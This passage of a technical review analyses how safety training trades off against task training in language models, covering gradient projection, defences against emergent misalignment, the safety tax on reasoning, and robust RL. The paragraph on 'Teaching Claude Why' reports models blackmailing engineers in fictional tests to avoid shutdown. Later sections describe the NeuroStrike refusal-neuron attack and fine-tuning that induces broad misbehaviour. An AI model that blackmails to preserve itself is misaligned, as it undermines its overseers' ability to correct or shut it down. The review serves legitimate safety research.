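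A flexible enough model can fit both the task data and the safety data on prompts that appear in only one of them. The shared-minimiser condition therefore holds on those prompts, and the weight on the safety loss doesn't affect the optimum. (A softmax model only approaches a probability of 1, but the conclusion is the same.) Added safety examples change the optimum only on prompts that both datasets cover.

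Two datasets rarely contain identical prompts, but a model with limited flexibility can treat different prompts as if they were the same. If a small model can't distinguish a question about killing a computer process from a request for help with violence, it has to compromise between answering and refusing on both.

### Prompts that neither dataset covers

The model's response to a prompt that appears in neither dataset does not affect the loss. That response depends on how the model generalises, which depends on the starting model and the training process.

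Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had used ordinary chats, but in the tests the models acted on their own with tools. The researchers hypothesise that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

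Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled three tests of misbehaviour. The assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave in every example, but this training reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1 percent. A dataset of 3 million tokens did equally well, although it contained only chats in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

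The remaining 15 percent could partly reflect unfinished training, since a test score doesn't measure how closely a model has fitted its training examples. The advice data are better evidence about generalisation, because the assistant in them never faces a temptation itself. Training on scenarios close to the tests also did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, so a developer who ran only the original tests would have overestimated the improvement.

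Documents that don't demonstrate chat behaviour can also have a large effect. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. After the same kind of generic chat training, the rate of blackmail was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without this material.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied such documents but kept the later alignment fine-tuning identical, and found that two models could end up with different values. Both models had the same fine-tuning objective, so a shift in its optimum can't explain the difference.

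### Conflicting gradients

A task gradient and a safety gradient conflict when their inner product is negative, so a small gradient step to reduce one loss would increase the other. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models on ordinary tasks while training them to refuse harmful requests. It found conflicts in "a large fraction" of training steps when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

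Frequent gradient conflicts don't show that the optimum has moved. For example, the losses (x + y − 2)² and y² have gradients (−2, −2) and (0, 2) at the point (0, 1). These gradients conflict because their inner product is −4, but both losses are minimized at (2, 0), and ordinary training on their sum ends there.

Gradient projection removes the conflicting part. If gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, the method replaces g₁ with

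g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which is at right angles to g₂. Gao and colleagues correct one of the two gradients, chosen at random at each step, and then add them.

At (0, 1), correcting the task gradient gives (−2, 0), and adding the safety gradient gives (−2, 2). Training moves against this direction, so x rises and y falls, as it should. Correcting the safety gradient instead gives (−1, 1), for a total of (−3, −1), so y rises and the safety loss increases. The paper's statement that the two objectives "always make progress in mutually non-opposing directions" is therefore too strong. Correcting both gradients gives (−3, 1), and a small enough step then reduces both losses.

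The corrected update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective. Wherever the gradients in this example conflict, the average update under random correction is

(2(x + y − 2) − y/2, (x + y − 2) + 3y/2).

If this were the gradient of a function, its first entry would change with y at the same rate as its second changes with x. The rates are 1.5 and 1, so no such function exists, and a developer can't find where projected training should end by minimising one.

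Training with projection can also stop at different points from ordinary training. With losses of (x − 1)² and x², the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1. Projecting both gradients reduces them to zero, so training stops wherever it enters that range, regardless of the weight. Projecting only one, chosen at random, leaves the other unchanged, so x moves towards 0 on some steps and towards 1 on others. With small steps and equal weights, x stays around 0.5, where the sum of the two losses is lowest.

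Gao and colleagues compared the three kinds of update on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their safety loss also trains the model to refuse when the neurons most closely tied to refusal are switched off, as they are in an attack called NeuroStrike. The table gives percentages for the film-review task.

| Training | Task accuracy | NeuroStrike success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety loss | 93 | 89 |
| Plain sum of both losses | 59 | 80 |
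| Both gradients corrected | 66 | 22 |
| One gradient corrected at random | 92 | 4 |

Training on the plain sum reduced the model's accuracy to close to that of guessing, which would get about half of the reviews right. The model was also much less safe than one trained with random correction. A model at the minimum of the sum can't have higher values of both losses than another model. If accuracy and attack success reflect the two losses, the plain-sum runs had not reached the minimum, and their poor results came from training rather than from a change in where the minimum lies.

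Random correction left a small trade-off between accuracy and safety. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered attack success from 8 to 2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 93 to 89 percent. Film reviews and harmful requests hardly overlap, so a flexible model at its optimum should not have to lose accuracy on the reviews to resist the attacks. But the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, which might not be flexible enough to fit both. The trade-off could also come from unfinished training, and accuracy and attack success alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

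### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to prevent it without blocking what the user wants the model to learn.

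They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter on four datasets of subtly harmful code or advice, for one epoch each. One defence added a KL penalty, with weight 0.1, for diverging from the original model on the training examples. Another penalised the distance between the fine-tuned and original models' internal activations. A third mixed in 5 percent harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the original model did.

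They also trained on two harmless tasks: algebra in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, and answering questions in Faroese. The table gives percentages, averaged over the four harmful datasets and the three versions of the algebra task. "Narrow misbehaviour" is how often the model reproduced the harmful behaviour it was trained on.

| Added term | Broad misbehaviour | Narrow misbehaviour | Swapped algebra | Faroese |
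|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Activation distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Chosen examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

These results largely fit the condition about overlap. The KL penalty and the task loss apply to the same prompts but are lowest for different responses, so the penalty has to move the optimum. The chosen examples cover other prompts, so a flexible model can fit both them and the task. The examples reduced broad misbehaviour slightly more than the KL penalty did, without weakening what the model learned from the narrow data. On the 32-billion-parameter version, however, the KL penalty did better, with 2.8 percent broad misbehaviour against 4.5 percent for the chosen examples.

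The KL penalty's complete failure on swapped algebra is harder to explain by a moved optimum. If the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million, then with a weight of 0.1 the penalised loss is lowest when the trained model gives it about 68 percent, or 91 percent if the code uses the other direction of KL. A model at the optimum should have learned much of the task. One pass through the data was probably too short, but the penalty could also have been stronger than its nominal weight if the code summed it over tokens while averaging the task loss. A longer run at the same weight would help distinguish these explanations.

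A starting score of zero doesn't explain the failure either. The original model also scored zero on the Faroese questions, and the penalised model learned to answer them slightly better than the unpenalised one.

Kaczér and colleagues found clearer signs of unfinished training in a reinforcement learning test with a smaller Qwen model on grade-school maths. Accuracy was 66 percent before training and 91 percent after training without a penalty. With KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it was 88, 78 and 61 percent. At a weight of 1, the average reward also fell, from 6.49 before training to 6.04. The original model's KL penalty is zero, so the average reward at the optimum of the penalised objective must be at least as high as the original model's. Unless the test problems differed greatly from the training problems, that run had not reached its optimum.

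The questions that measure broad misbehaviour appear in neither the task data nor the penalty. A penalty could reduce such misbehaviour simply by making the model learn less from the harmful examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour generally increased as the loss on the narrow data fell, so a fair comparison should hold that loss fixed.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for models that had learned the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. It fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules and found no run with a similar or lower training loss and meaningfully better behaviour. This suggests that changing the schedule doesn't lead training to a safer solution, but the test covered only one model and one dataset. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different ones that were equally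 bad.

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, training with the chosen examples reduced broad misbehaviour but left narrow misbehaviour as common as without a defence. The reduction therefore probably doesn't come from unfinished training on the harmful data, which suggests that the model converged to a safer solution. With the KL penalty, narrow misbehaviour also fell by nearly half, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty moved the optimum or only slowed learning.

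The measurements are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that misalignment rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same responses. The supervised scores in the table above come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

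### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Developers often train a model to reason before training it to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the safety training affected reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal paired each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

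| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals made the model much safer but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that this order of training seems to make a trade-off unavoidable. But the safety stage contained no reasoning problems, so its loss didn't penalize the model for getting worse at them. The lower accuracy is therefore a change on prompts that the safety stage didn't cover, rather than a compromise between two losses, and more training on the same data probably wouldn't reverse it.

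The experiment can't show whether one model could both refuse reliably and reason well. Mixing reasoning problems into the second, safety stage would test this. If reasoning recovered without a loss of safety, the trade-off would come from the lack of reasoning problems in that stage.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This is a useful measure of the loss, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a real conflict between objectives, missing reasoning data or a run that stopped too early.

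The style of the safety examples also matters. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek model. Training a related 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on them lowered its accuracy on a set of science questions only slightly, from 55.6 to 54.6 percent. Harmful answers also fell by a small amount, from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suggested that examples closer to a model's own way of writing do less damage.

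*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, fine-tuning on the rewritten examples improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent while maintaining safety. Reasoning also tended to suffer more when the examples were further from the model's usual output. Much of the reasoning loss was therefore unnecessary for safety, which is evidence against a large conflict between safety and reasoning.

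### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

The reverse problem arises when a developer trains a model to be safe and a customer then fine-tunes it on other data. That data may contain no safety examples, so the developer can influence the result only through the starting model.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the first stage, which uses reinforcement learning. Instead of the average reward, they maximise the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL distance of the trained one could have. For each prompt, this leads to the objective

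−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)],

where r is the reward and E is the average over the model's responses. When λ is very large, this is simply the average reward. A smaller λ gives more importance to responses with low rewards.

This change moves the optimum only if the objective includes a KL penalty towards the reference model. Without that penalty, always giving the highest-reward response is still best. In the earlier two-response example with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, setting λ to 0.2 lowers the better response's share at the optimum from 45 percent to about 15 percent.

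In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, the two objectives produced similar results at the end of the first stage. But after fine-tuning on general instructions or grade-school maths, models trained with the robust method refused more harmful requests than models trained with ordinary GRPO. This wasn't simply because they had learned less from fine-tuning. After the maths fine-tuning, a Mistral model trained with the robust method solved 56.2 percent of the maths problems, compared with 55.5 percent for the GRPO version.

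A version of the experiment without safety data gives clearer numbers. In this version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on competition maths and then fine-tuned on code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The scores after code training are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

| First stage | Maths, before code training | Maths, after | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
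| Robust, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| Robust, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| Robust, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |

All four models had the same fine-tuning objective in the second stage and ended with nearly the same coding score. The GRPO model lost 31 points in maths, while the model trained with λ = 2 lost only 8.5, so learning to code did not require the larger loss. Many solutions were about equally good at coding, and the starting model influenced which one training reached.

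This design is better than a before-and-after comparison at ruling out weaker learning as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that code training had finished. In the safety experiments, the safety reward fell as fine-tuning moved the models further from their starting point, and the robust method mainly slowed that decline. The code objective doesn't reward maths, so a longer run could reduce the remaining advantage.
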